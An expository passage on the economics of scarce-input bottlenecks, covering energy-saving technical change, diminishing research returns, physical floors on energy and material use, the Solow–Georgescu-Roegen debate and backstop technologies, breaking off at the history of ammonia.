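Hassler and colleagues estimate a frontier that bulges slightly outward. It covers growth rates, so output has no ceiling, whereas a frontier of the same shape over levels would cap output. The same trade-off is available every year, however efficient the economy already is.

The table extends the projected long-run growth rates over several centuries, with every quantity starting at 1.

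| Years | Fuel use per year | Fuel per unit of output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1/31 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1/950 | 46 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1/28,000,000 | about 15,000 |

This is erosion without end: even after five centuries, the economy still cannot do without fuel.

B has to grow this quickly partly because Hassler and colleagues leave new energy sources out of their main model. They do discuss solar power separately. If it eventually provides a constant flow of energy, energy use no longer has to fall, and B needs to grow only as fast as output, about 2 per cent a year. Research moves back towards capital and labour, and energy's share declines, but only from about 7.0 to 6.6 per cent with the journal version's parameter values.

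The 2021 world model also lets green energy expand. Producers make it from ordinary goods and a fixed factor such as land, so its unit cost rises as they make more, and users can do without oil altogether. In Hassler and colleagues' numerical example, green energy grows at half the rate of output in the long run, and growth in B makes up the other half. With these new sources, the energy saving needed to sustain growth falls from about 3.5 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. But B must keep rising for as long as energy supply grows more slowly than output.

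The speed of adjustment also matters, and *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2024) studies it for climate policy. In an earlier draft (Casey 2017), each machine needs a fixed amount of energy, and research lowers that amount only for the next generation of machines. Research still produces a constant energy share in the long run, but until then owners of old machines keep using as much energy as before.

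The usual Cobb-Douglas model, which assumes an elasticity of one at all times, leaves out this delay and so overstates how much a given series of energy taxes reduces total energy use. Casey (2018) estimated that cumulative energy use under the same taxes would be 24 per cent higher than the Cobb-Douglas model predicts. Casey's 2018 model also has a large rebound. When a government requires more efficient machines, the cost of running them falls, people use them more, and much of the expected saving disappears. Reducing the energy required per unit of output may therefore not reduce total energy use by much.

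### Testing the premise

These projections depend on the assumption that the trade-off between the two growth rates stays the same however efficient the economy becomes. The US record covers about 60 years, in which B rose roughly 2.4-fold. But the projection requires B to rise 31-fold over a century, an annual rate well above the 2.54 per cent that the US averaged after 1973.

The slow progress before 1973 does not count against the premise. In the 2021 world model, oil is plentiful at first and capital is scarce, so researchers concentrate on capital and labour, B grows slowly, and oil use rises for 46 years before it declines. In standard models of a finite resource, use falls from the start. The simulation shows that the premise is compatible with decades of rising oil use, but it is not an independent test, because it uses the same frontier and parameter values as the US model, and Hassler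 and colleagues chose the starting conditions as an illustration.

In *Fueling growth when oil peaks* (2013; journal version 2014), André and Smulders use a model to explain the same history by the falling cost of extraction. As extraction became cheaper, energy supply grew faster than the workforce and energy became cheaper relative to labour. This made energy-saving inventions less profitable, and energy's share of income fell.

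This cannot continue indefinitely. The price of oil covers the cost of extraction and a premium for scarcity, and as the premium grows, cheaper extraction has less and less effect on the price. Energy's share then rises above its initial level and growth slows, although faster productivity growth partly offsets the slowdown. In this model too, the lack of energy saving in the past reflects a weak incentive and does not show how hard the saving would have been.

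The evidence for the trade-off is thin. Hassler and colleagues compare three periods, 1949–1973, 1973–1983 and 1983–2011, and find that B grew faster when A grew more slowly. They attribute part of the 1970s productivity slowdown to the effort to save energy. If the slowdown had other causes, saving energy slows other productivity growth less than they estimate, and the long-run share would be lower. On the other hand, they note that studies of particular technologies tend to find somewhat less scope for substitution than they find in aggregate data. This could be because some of the aggregate saving comes from a changing mix of products.

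One important parameter is how fast B would grow if all research went into energy. In their main estimation, Hassler and colleagues started from an assumed range for this rate, centred on 20 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The data moved the centre to about 18 per cent but barely narrowed the range, leaving the standard deviation at 3 points. They report that the results are not particularly sensitive to the starting value. However, no period in their record comes close to putting all research into energy, so the far end of the frontier rests mostly on an assumption about the frontier's shape, although experience gives some support for the middle.

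The premise also conflicts with Nordhaus's objection that such a frontier does not depend on the savings already made. Economists at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (2022) raised a similar doubt in a talk on models of directed research, asking whether researchers can keep building on earlier work indefinitely or will eventually run out of ideas. A physical floor would end the erosion, but diminishing returns would slow it much earlier, and they are hard to detect in the US data.

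According to Hassler and colleagues, B grew faster and A grew more slowly until the mid-1980s. By then energy was becoming cheaper, so in their model research would move back to capital and labour. But B would also have slowed if engineers had made the easiest savings first. A long period of expensive energy could distinguish between these explanations. If the premise is correct, the same research effort should make B grow as fast in the third decade of high prices as in the first.

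## Diminishing returns to saving one input

American energy saving slowed after the mid-1980s, possibly because of one of two kinds of diminishing returns. The easy savings may have run out, so that a year of research saved less fuel than before. Or cheaper fuel may have left fewer firms willing to pay for research, even if a year of it saved as much fuel as ever. Saving can also slow because one use of an input cannot shrink, even while research on all its other uses goes well.

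### Savings that get harder to find

In this section, A stands for output per unit of the scarce input, relative to its starting level, so the input requirement is proportional to 1/A. A common way to describe research that gets harder is

growth rate of A = c × effort × A^(−b),

where c measures how productive research is at the start and b how quickly it gets harder. At b = 0, constant effort produces constant growth, which is what Kennedy's frontier assumes. At b = 2, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces to a quarter.

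If effort stays constant, A^b grows by the same amount every year, because its yearly increase is b × A^b × (growth rate of A), which equals b × c × effort. Starting from a growth rate g, this gives

A = (1 + b·g·t)^(1/b)

after t years. With g at 3 per cent and b = 2, the bracket reaches 7 after a century, and A has risen by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. If growth had stayed at 3 per cent, A would have risen about 20-fold.

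| b | A after 100 years | Growth rate by then | Years until A has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3% | 77 |
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 1.9% | 97 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.75% | 300 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.43% | 1,650 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.30% | 11,100 |

A has no ceiling in any row, so the erosion never ends. The dye works whose water requirement fell to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting level was an example of b = 1. But at b = 2, a hundredfold saving would take more than 160,000 years, which is in practice a ceiling. The input remains necessary throughout, so this process never removes the bottleneck. The formula sets no minimum for the input requirement, but a real process may have one.

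More research effort can fully offset this slowdown, but only if it keeps rising in proportion to A^b. At b = 2 and 3 per cent growth, the number of researchers must double about every 12 years, a 400-fold increase over a century. Doubling effort only once raises A after a century from 2.6 to 3.6, but by then the growth rate is 0.46 per cent instead of 0.43. The whole-economy model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) has the same property, in that devoting more resources to research raises long-run levels but leaves long-run growth rates unchanged.

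The value of b could also be negative, if each advance gives researchers better tools for the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same law to the computation needed to train AI systems. They distinguish growth that fizzles out (b above zero), steady exponential growth (b = 0) and acceleration (b below zero). They report that the evidence suggests b is above zero in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They also allow for the possibility that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, in which case effort has to grow even faster to keep up the pace.

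### What the measurements of research productivity show

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by the effective number of researchers, for particular products, for firms and for the US economy. In the law above, this ratio equals c × A^(−b). It had fallen sharply in every case they studied. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law is a case of saving an input, since a denser chip uses less silicon per transistor.

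The 18-fold fall has to be set against the progress made in the meantime. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a critique of the paper, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) use figures that imply a 1.16-million-fold rise in transistors per chip between 1971 and 2014. Growth stayed roughly constant, so A^b must have risen as much as effort did, which makes b about 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 15 per cent. The law implies that the count would still have risen about 700-fold if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level.

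The figures for the whole economy look worse. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. If productivity grows at 2 per cent a year, for example, that implies a b of about 2.7.

Guzey and colleagues object that these results depend on what counts as an idea. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the transistor count, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Both figures fit the same data and the same b of 0.2. For a bottleneck, the percentage is the relevant measure, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the cap on output by 1 per cent at any level. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues print with their critique, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit, and restate their claim as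 saying that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They add that the claim is stronger still where growth has been only linear and research effort has risen, which in terms of the law means a b above 1.

The case studies are hard to compare because they use different units. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth, and found that research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25 for heart disease and various cancers. Those factors can't be compared directly with the factor of 18 for chips.

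The estimate for the whole economy has a more serious problem. It uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure fell about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16 per cent. Much besides invention clearly affects it, so the b of 2.7 is weak evidence about how hard invention has become.

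The semiconductor result is more robust. When Bloom and colleagues leave out research unrelated to chips, the rise in the number of researchers falls from 18-fold to eightfold, and b falls to 0.15. Guzey and colleagues show that further adjustments, such as for less talented researchers and slower companies, could eliminate the rise. But those adjustments are hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant.

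Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, looked for the slowdown in 45 years of patenting by US firms. Patents per unit of research spending have been rising, and the link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remains after they control for patenting has declined. This suggests that much of the economy-wide slowdown comes from something other than research, which is another reason to distrust a high b drawn from aggregate data. However, patent counts do not measure how much water or fuel each invention saves, so the result has little bearing on any particular input.

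Critics have also argued that individual technologies always run into diminishing returns, and that growth continues because new fields open up. Bloom made a similar point in an interview, which is why his paper also examines the whole economy. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post, argues that growth depends on the balance between ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. Better research methods raise c in the law and can delay the slowdown for any input. New fields help less with a particular bottleneck, unless they offer another way to do the job. The case studies are therefore better evidence about bottlenecks than the aggregate figures.

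### Savings that stop paying

Invention can also slow down when research is as productive as ever. Suppose the dye works spends $100 a day on water at a constant price. Halving the water per unit of cloth saves $50 a day, halving it again saves $25, and a third halving saves $12.50. If each halving costs $10 a day in research and equipment, the owner stops after the third, because a fourth would save only $6.25. The water requirement then stays at one eighth of its original level, even though b is zero and the fourth halving would be as easy as the first.

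When the input is a bottleneck for a whole market, its price also falls. The table uses the CES function with an elasticity of one half and equal starting shares. The supplies of water and labour stay fixed, and only the efficiency of water use rises.

| Efficiency of water use | Output | Water's share of income | Output gained from 1% more efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.33% |
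| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.01% |

As water is used more efficiently, labour becomes the limit on output and an extra unit of water adds less. By the third row, the price of water measured in cloth has fallen by two thirds. Each unit of cloth also takes less water to make, so water's share of income falls for both reasons, and the gain from saving more falls with it. Water is a bottleneck because the elasticity is below one, and for the same reason successful saving reduces the incentive to continue. If the elasticity were one, water's share would stay at 50 per cent however efficient the works became. If it were above one, saving would raise the share and strengthen the incentive.

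The incentive to save water returns if water becomes scarcer again. If the workforce in the third row also grew tenfold, output would rise to ten times its starting level and water's share would go back to 50 per cent. Induced innovation can therefore keep eroding the bottleneck indefinitely if the other inputs keep growing or the supply of the scarce one shrinks, as in the model by Hassler and colleagues. If scarcity stops growing, saving stalls at a level that depends on prices and research costs.

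Scarcity-driven invention is unlikely to remove a bottleneck, because as an input's share approaches zero, so does the reward for eliminating what remains. An invention made for other reasons might still remove it.

More research effort can offset this kind of slowdown too, if someone pays for it. A government could fund work on water saving after firms had lost interest, and the water requirement would keep falling. But the gain would be small. In the last row of the table, doubling the efficiency of water use again would raise output by only half a per cent, because water has almost stopped limiting it.

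Counting researchers would help separate the two explanations for the slowdown in energy saving. If the reward had shrunk, fewer people would be working on saving energy, but each would achieve about as much as before. If savings had become harder to find, each researcher would achieve less.

### Parts that cannot shrink

So far, A has described the use of an input as a whole. But an input usually has several uses, and the total requirement is the sum of the amounts they need. Suppose that each unit of cloth takes 10 units of water, 9 for rinsing and 1 for dissolving the dye, and that nobody can reduce the amount for dissolving.

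| Cut in rinsing water | Total water per unit of cloth | Total saving | Dissolving's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 10% |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 5.3-fold | 53% |
| 100-fold | 1.09 | 9.2-fold | 92% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.009 | 9.9-fold | 99% |

Even if rinsing needed no water, total use would fall only tenfold. In general, if a fraction u of the original use cannot be cut, total use can fall by a factor of at most 1/u. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to question how much faster parallel computers could become. If a program spends 10 per cent of its running time on steps that must run one after another, splitting the rest among 100 processors makes it 9.2 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster.

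Invention here erodes the bottleneck only up to a ceiling. More research on rinsing cannot raise that ceiling, and after the hundredfold cut it can bring almost no further gain. Only progress on dissolving would help, and by then firms have a strong reason to seek it because dissolving accounts for most of their water use. A new dye that needed no water to dissolve would eliminate that use, but removing the bottleneck would also require eliminating the water used for rinsing.

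Savings have a ceiling only if some part of water use cannot shrink. Suppose that rinsing takes 90 per cent of the water at first and dissolving takes the rest, and that the amount used for rinsing halves every decade while the amount used for dissolving halves every 50 years. Total use then falls about 39-fold in the first century and keeps falling. The annual decline slows from about 6 per cent at the start to 1.4 per cent, the rate for dissolving, because the part that improves most slowly eventually makes up nearly all of the total.

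The rule also applies only to quantities that add up. The total water used for rinsing, for example, is the number of rinses multiplied by the water used in each. Even if cloth always needs at least one rinse, the total can keep falling toward zero if the water per rinse can. An engineer who lists the limits on a process therefore has to know which parts add and which multiply.

When some part of an input's use cannot shrink, the slowdown in total saving is easy to mistake for the one the power law predicts, in which every doubling of A reduces its growth rate by the same proportion. Suppose steady research cuts rinsing water by a constant percentage each year while dissolving water stays fixed. The first doubling of A reduces its growth rate by 11 per cent, the second by 25 per cent and the third by 67 per cent, and the tenfold limit on savings rules out a fourth. An economist who fitted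 the power law to the first doubling would estimate b at about 0.17, close to the figure for computer chips, and would predict savings far beyond that limit.

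## Physical floors under energy and material use

The floor in the dye works example, the water needed for dissolving, was an assumption. For real products, the argument for a floor is based on physics and has four steps.

1. A physical product contains matter, and making it takes work.
2. For a given product, both have a minimum above zero.
3. Output per unit of material or energy therefore has an upper limit.
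4. So with a fixed supply of material or energy, output has a ceiling, and saving has to end.

The first two steps come from physics, and the other two follow by arithmetic. Economists mostly disagree about whether a growing economy has to keep making the same products.

### The matter in a product

Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, derived the limit for materials from conservation of mass. The paper appeared in a journal in 2004. Suppose a factory takes in R kilograms of a resource and turns out Y kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. Let m be the fraction of the product that consists of the resource, after capital and labour have reduced it as far as they can, and let w be the fraction of the waste that does. Everything that goes in must come out, so

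R = m × Y + w × W.

If each unit of product needs at least m units of a resource, Y units need at least m × Y, and any further use is waste. Waste cannot be negative, so m × Y is at most R, the total amount of the resource used, and the average product Y/R is at most 1/m. For example, if a kilogram of product needs at least 100 grams of the resource, a kilogram of the resource yields at most 10 kilograms of product.

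The same limit holds for the marginal product, the output that one more kilogram adds. That kilogram also ends up in the product or the waste, so it adds at most 1/m unless it reduces the total waste. Baumgärtner takes it as obvious that it doesn't. If returns are diminishing, the limit holds even without that assumption, because the last kilogram adds no more than the average one.

Growth models usually assume that resource use has no physical floor. Under the Inada conditions, the marginal product of an input rises without limit as its amount approaches zero. An economy can then keep producing with ever smaller amounts of a resource. Conservation of mass rules this out for any material that the product contains.

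Switching between materials does not remove the limit. Baumgärtner also models an economy that makes intermediate goods from any number of resources and combines them into one final good. The model places no restriction on how easily one resource can replace another. A unit of any material that ends up in the final good can still yield only a limited amount of that good, and every physical good contains at least one material. The proof does not apply to immaterial services or to materials that help make a good without ending up in it, such as catalysts.

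For a given product, a firm can save only the material it wastes. The economist Jeroen van den Bergh takes the same view in *Materials, Capital, Direct/Indirect Substitution and Mass Balance Production Functions*. A workshop that turns 60 per cent of its metal into parts can cut its metal use per part by at most 40 per cent, however many machines or workers it adds.

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, each technique has a bounded average product. Conservation of mass also limits B, the multiplier on the scarce input.

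But the proof measures output in kilograms, so a carmaker that halves the weight of its cars and sells as many as before counts as having halved its output. The limit on cars per tonne of steel depends on how light a car can be, which conservation of mass does not determine.

### The least work that will do the job

The second law of thermodynamics sets a floor under energy use. Turning a kilogram of aluminium back into oxide could yield at most about 29 megajoules of work, or 8.1 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Making the metal from the oxide must take at least that much. Otherwise a machine could make aluminium, turn it back into oxide and have work left over after every cycle, which would be perpetual motion.

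In practice, smelters get some of this work from carbon consumed in the cell, which leaves a minimum of about 5.1 kWh of electricity. The metal leaves the cell molten, at about 960°C, and supplying that heat brings the total to about 6.0 kWh.

For steel and ammonia, the minimum in the table is likewise the work you could recover by turning the iron back into ore, or the ammonia back into air and water. For desalination, it is the work of pressing half the seawater through an ideal membrane. The pressure required starts at about 27 bar and rises as the remaining water gets saltier. For lighting, it is the energy in the light itself. A watt of good white light contains about 350 lumens, a unit that weights light by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength.

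The early and current figures are approximate and don't come from a single survey. They are good enough to show roughly how much room remains, but not to rank the processes.

| Process | Early | Best today | Minimum | Gain so far | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting, kWh of electricity per kg | 50 (1890s) | 12.5 | 6.0 | 4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Steel from ore, gigajoules per tonne | 50 (about 1960) | 16 | 6.6 | 3.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
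| Ammonia, gigajoules per tonne | 100 (1910s) | 28 | 20 | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Desalination, kWh per cubic metre | 16 (about 1970) | 2 | 1.04 | 8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Lighting, watts per 1,000 lumens | 500 (1880s) | 5 | 2.9 | 100-fold | 1.8-fold |

All five processes have less room left to improve than they have already improved. If each improved at 2.54 per cent a year, the rate at which US energy-saving technology grew after 1973, ammonia production would reach its minimum energy use in about 13 years and steel production in about 35.

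No plant will reach the minimum of 1.04 kWh per cubic metre, because that figure assumes an infinitely slow process. An ordinary desalination plant pushes all its water through the membrane at one pressure, which must be high enough for the saltiest brine at the end. That takes at least 1.5 kWh per cubic metre, which leaves only a 1.3-fold gain. Engineers can get closer to the minimum by dividing the process into stages or installing more membrane, but each further energy saving costs more capital than the last. This is the trade-off on the innovation possibility frontier, and here B has a definite maximum.

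A minimum also depends on what one counts as energy use. *Regional patterns of global industrial energy demands as a foundation for modelling* (Kerekeš, Burdack and colleagues, 2025) lists current best and theoretical minimum values for the most energy-intensive industries. It sets the minimum heat for methanol at zero because the reaction releases heat, and it counts the natural gas or coal that becomes part of the product separately, as feedstock. A methanol plant that reached this minimum would therefore still need gas or coal.

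### How much could the whole economy save?

Heavy industry is much closer to the limits of energy saving than other uses of energy are. According to *Industry 1.61803*, coal and other energy make up about a third of the cost of crude steel, so steelmakers already have strong reasons to save energy. The paper estimates that industry can cut its energy intensity by at most about another 27 per cent, at high cost.

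In *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency*, Jonathan Cullen (2009) traced the world's energy from fuels to final services and divided the equipment that uses it into two groups. Conversion devices, such as engines and burners, turn energy into a more useful form. Passive systems, such as houses and cars, then lose that energy as low-temperature heat while providing warmth or transport.

Cullen calculated theoretical limits for conversion devices using exergy, which measures energy by the work it could do, and found a potential saving of 89 per cent, or about a ninefold reduction. Burners account for much of this saving. A gas boiler delivers nearly all the heat of its flame to the house, but when it is 0°C outside, an ideal heat pump could keep a room at 20°C using work equal to only 7 per cent of the heat delivered.

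For passive systems, Cullen used practical limits from engineering models and found that changes such as better insulation and lighter vehicles could save 73 per cent. Theoretical limits would have been of little use because keeping things warm or moving them along level ground, unlike making them, takes no minimum amount of work. A perfectly insulated house would need no heating, and a car without friction or air resistance could travel between two places at the same height on no net energy.

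Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011), in *Reducing energy demand*, used this analysis to estimate that good design could avoid 73 per cent of the world's energy demand. The figure depends on what counts as practical, and could turn out too low or too high. According to New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011), it assumes that buildings meet the PassivHaus limit of 15 kWh of heating per square metre, but Nick Eyre of the University of Oxford pointed out that builders can already do better. It also assumes cars weighing 300 kilograms, which Julian Allwood admitted would be at risk in collisions with the heavier vehicles now on the road.

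If the two savings multiply evenly across all uses, which is a rough assumption, they combine to about 34-fold. In the long-run projection by Hassler and colleagues, fuel per unit of output falls 31-fold in a century. At that rate, their economy would use up all of this potential, including the unattainable theoretical part, in just over a century. The practical savings in passive systems would last less than 40 years. After that, fuel per unit of output could keep falling only if the output itself changed or other sources replaced fuel.

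In *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013) examined whether technology could halve the total energy used to produce steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium by 2050 while output doubled. These five materials dominate energy use in material production. Meeting the target would require a 75 per cent cut in energy per tonne. The researchers estimated the effect of four technical strategies, regardless of cost, starting with the use of the best available technology everywhere. MIT News reported that even the most aggressive scenario achieved a cut of only about 50 per cent, which would leave total energy use unchanged if output doubled.

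These percentages are hard to compare because the studies hold different things constant. Gutowski and colleagues hold the tonnes of material constant, while Cullen and colleagues hold the service constant and let the house or car change. The potential saving is larger when designers have more freedom to change the product. *Industry 1.61803* describes the same pattern in industry, with small expected savings from efficient processes and very large ones from delivering today's services in a different form.

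### Directed research with a floor

In the model by Hassler and colleagues, energy-saving technology can improve forever. The table instead caps the level of that technology, B, at ten times its starting value. It assumes an elasticity of one half, equal starting shares and a constant flow of energy. The other inputs, including improvements to them, grow by 2 per cent a year, and research keeps B growing at the same rate until it reaches the cap.

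| Years | Other inputs | B | Output | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 116 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 151 | 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 67% |
| 233 | 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 91% |
| 349 | 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 99% |

For the first 116 years, energy's share is constant and output grows at 2 per cent, as it would without a limit. After B stops growing, the other inputs continue to grow, but energy increasingly limits production. Output levels off at a ceiling below 20, so invention has only eroded the bottleneck.

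A low elasticity makes the ceiling much lower. With an elasticity of 0.02, which is within the range Hassler and colleagues found for US energy, and an energy share of 7 per cent when B stops rising, output can rise by only about another 6 per cent, however fast the other inputs grow. In most of their long-run results, energy's low share of income reflects successful research, but a low share would not protect the economy once research could no longer raise B.

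If energy comes from a finite stock, the outcome is worse, because output falls with fuel use. Their result of a stable energy share also requires that research can always make B grow fast enough, which the floor prevents. The share then goes to 100 per cent, as in their model without directed research.

The incentives are the reverse of those at the dye works, where saving water made it cheap. At a physical floor, the input gets more expensive every year and the reward for saving it is at its highest, but research on the old process no longer saves any of it. Firms therefore have a reason to spend their research money on other inputs.

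### Physical output or value

Economists have argued about such ceilings since 1972, when the report *The Limits to Growth* warned that resource depletion could lead to collapse. Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz responded with growth models, which Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and his former student Herman Daly attacked. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) traces the debate from the 1970s to a direct exchange between the two sides in 1997.

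In 1974 Solow accepted that if each unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, a finite pool yields only finite output, and no positive level of consumption can last forever. He thought this made the problem uninteresting, so he assumed that there was no such minimum. With a Cobb-Douglas function, he then showed that a constant population could consume the same amount forever if output responds more strongly to capital than to the resource.

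Stiglitz got a similar result from technical progress. If the resource's share is 5 per cent and technology raises output by 0.1 per cent a year, this has the same effect as making the resource 2 per cent more effective every year. Consumption per head can then hold steady as long as the population grows by less than 2 per cent a year.

Both results assume a function that puts no limit on resource productivity, so neither shows that the productivity of a real resource is unlimited. Stiglitz cited estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put the elasticity above one, but he conceded that a pessimist could expect it to fall as resources became scarcer. Couix notes that past data cannot settle whether it would.

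Georgescu-Roegen's case also had gaps. In 1975 he based it on Sadi Carnot's limit to the efficiency of heat engines, which he applied to the energy spent on extracting energy. Couix objects that Carnot's result does not directly apply, because the energy in oil does not come from the energy spent drilling for it. Georgescu-Roegen later argued that building capital uses up resources too, but Solow's model already included this.

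His better argument was that capital and labour transform materials into products, so adding more of them can only reduce waste. Daly illustrated this in 1997 by noting that Solow's production function implies a cook could make a cake a thousand times bigger with the same ingredients by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens. For a given cake, Daly's objection is correct, and it is the same as the argument from conservation of mass.

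Solow and Stiglitz gave two main replies, the first of which was about time. Solow thought the entropy law had no practical importance for "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe", and Stiglitz said the models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years. That is long enough to reach the floors, because 50 years of saving at 2.54 per cent a year comes to a 3.5-fold gain, more than remains in any of the five processes in the table.

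In the economists' second and better reply, Stiglitz argued that they measure output by the value of the services it provides, not in physical units. On this view, the floors apply to particular products, but an economy can change what it makes. Van den Bergh largely agrees and finds no identifiable limit to the services or value that people can get from a given amount of material. But he also reports the objection that services need buildings, infrastructure and energy.

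Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim. Conservation laws set limits in kilograms and joules, while growth theory measures output in value, and nobody in the dispute worked out how the physical quantities relate to value.

The answer may depend partly on what people want to consume. If physical floors hold the output of material goods constant while immaterial services become ever more plentiful, living standards can still rise without limit, provided people readily accept more services in place of more goods. Otherwise, material goods become a bottleneck in consumption and cap living standards, just as a scarce input caps output. Stiglitz's reply therefore succeeds only if goods and services are good enough substitutes, and measuring output in value does not guarantee that they are.

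### Light and cars

The best lamps are within a factor of two of the maximum possible efficiency for white light, but people could still use much less energy to see, because most of the light in a room never reaches their eyes. Lighting a 20-square-metre room brightly enough to read in takes about 10,000 lumens, while lighting only the page takes about 30, a saving of more than 300-fold with the same lamp technology. Even then, only about one part in 45,000 of the light that falls on the page enters the reader's eyes.

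In principle, reading needs only a tiny fraction of the energy that the limit on lamps suggests. It still needs some, since nobody can see without light, and a pleasantly lit room is a different service. The minimum energy needed to see is so low that other limits, such as the number of hours people spend awake, would matter long before it did.

A car is harder to shrink because its material is part of the service it provides. Suppose an ordinary car weighs 1,300 kilograms and lasts 200,000 kilometres, or 6.5 grams of material per kilometre. The 300-kilogram car in Cullen and colleagues' work would reduce that to 1.5 grams. Doubling the car's life would reduce it to 0.75 grams, and recovering 90 per cent of the material when the car is scrapped would cut the need for new material to 0.075 grams, about 87 times less than for the ordinary car.

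Only some of these savings have clear limits. A car has to hold and protect its passengers, so its weight cannot fall toward zero. The distance it can travel over its lifetime has no obvious maximum, although repairs also use materials. Recycling always loses some material in practice. Sharing a car wears it out sooner, so it reduces the material used per kilometre only if the car would otherwise have been scrapped because of its age.

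Even with perfect recycling and cars that never wore out, the supply of material would limit how many people could travel by car at once. If each car weighed 300 kilograms and carried one person, 300 million kilograms of material would make enough cars for at most a million people to travel at the same time. But the number of people and the hours they want to spend travelling may limit demand first. Their incomes could keep rising if they spent the extra money on things other than more cars.

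## Replacing an input instead of saving it

A physical limit applies to only one way of doing a job. No improvement in smelting can reduce the energy needed to make aluminium below the physical minimum, but a window maker can use wood instead. The clearest cases of a bottleneck disappearing come from this kind of replacement, using either a different input or a new source of the same one.

Replacing an input can remove a cap on output even if nobody learns to use less of it. Suppose each unit of cloth takes one worker and 10 units of water, and the river supplies 100 units of water a year. The dye works can also distil seawater, which takes two workers for every 10 units. The first 10 units of cloth need 10 workers, and every further unit needs three. A hundred workers then make 40 units of cloth, and a thousand make 340. Output can grow without limit as workers are added, although each unit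 of cloth still takes 10 units of water. The price of 10 units of water can never exceed the wages of two workers, because above that the owner would distil instead.

### Backstop technology

Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, called such a source a backstop technology, meaning a set of processes that can meet demand and has a virtually infinite resource base, even if it costs far more than present methods.

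His simplest example has a finite stock of oil that costs nothing to extract, and nuclear power as the backstop. An owner of oil can sell it now and earn interest on the money, or wait for a higher price. Some owners will sell each year while others wait only if the price rises at the rate of interest. When the oil runs out, users pay what the backstop costs, so the price must reach that level at the switch and cannot go above it. Working backwards gives

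price today = backstop cost × e^(−interest rate × years until the switch).

The table assumes a backstop cost of $10 per unit and an interest rate of 5 per cent.

| Year | Price with 40 years of oil left | Price with 80 years of oil left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.35 | $0.18 |
| 20 | $3.68 | $0.50 |
| 40 | $10 | $1.35 |
| 80 | $10 | $10 |
| 100 | $10 | $10 |

The right-hand column also shows what happens if the stock stays the same and users halve their consumption. Saving postpones the switch and makes oil cheaper in the meantime, but the price ends at $10 either way. Nordhaus's full model of world energy left out saving by final users because he held their demand fixed whatever the price. He estimated that the resources then economical to recover would run cars for about 70 years, but that electricity from breeder reactors, which make fuel from common uranium, could run them for about 100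 million years.

Inventors may get little warning from the price. When extraction costs make up most of the price, the premium for scarcity stays small for a long time before it becomes the larger part. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the premium starts at 5 per cent of the price and the interest rate is 10 per cent, so the price rises by 8 per cent in the first decade, 19 per cent in the second and 41 per cent in the third. If a replacement takes 30 years to develop, inventors who wait for a clear rise in price may start too late.

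Nordhaus was also wrong about which technology would become the backstop. Breeder reactors remain rare, and Verbruggen, in *Backstop technology*, calls the choice of nuclear power unfounded. Nordhaus left out solar power because the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as a conventional plant, but solar has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Such errors also matter within the theory, because oil is cheap today in the model only if its owners expect a backstop. If they are mistaken, they will sell too much oil too soon.

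### Ammonia

In the nineteenth century, farmers who wanted more nitrogen than manure and legumes could supply bought guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, from Peru. Peru exported more than 10 million tonnes of it between 1840 and 1880 and exhausted its best deposits. Farmers then turned to nitrate from Chile's desert. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the nitrate would run out within decades, and that the world would face a wheat shortage unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and in 1913 the German company BASF opened the first factory to use it.

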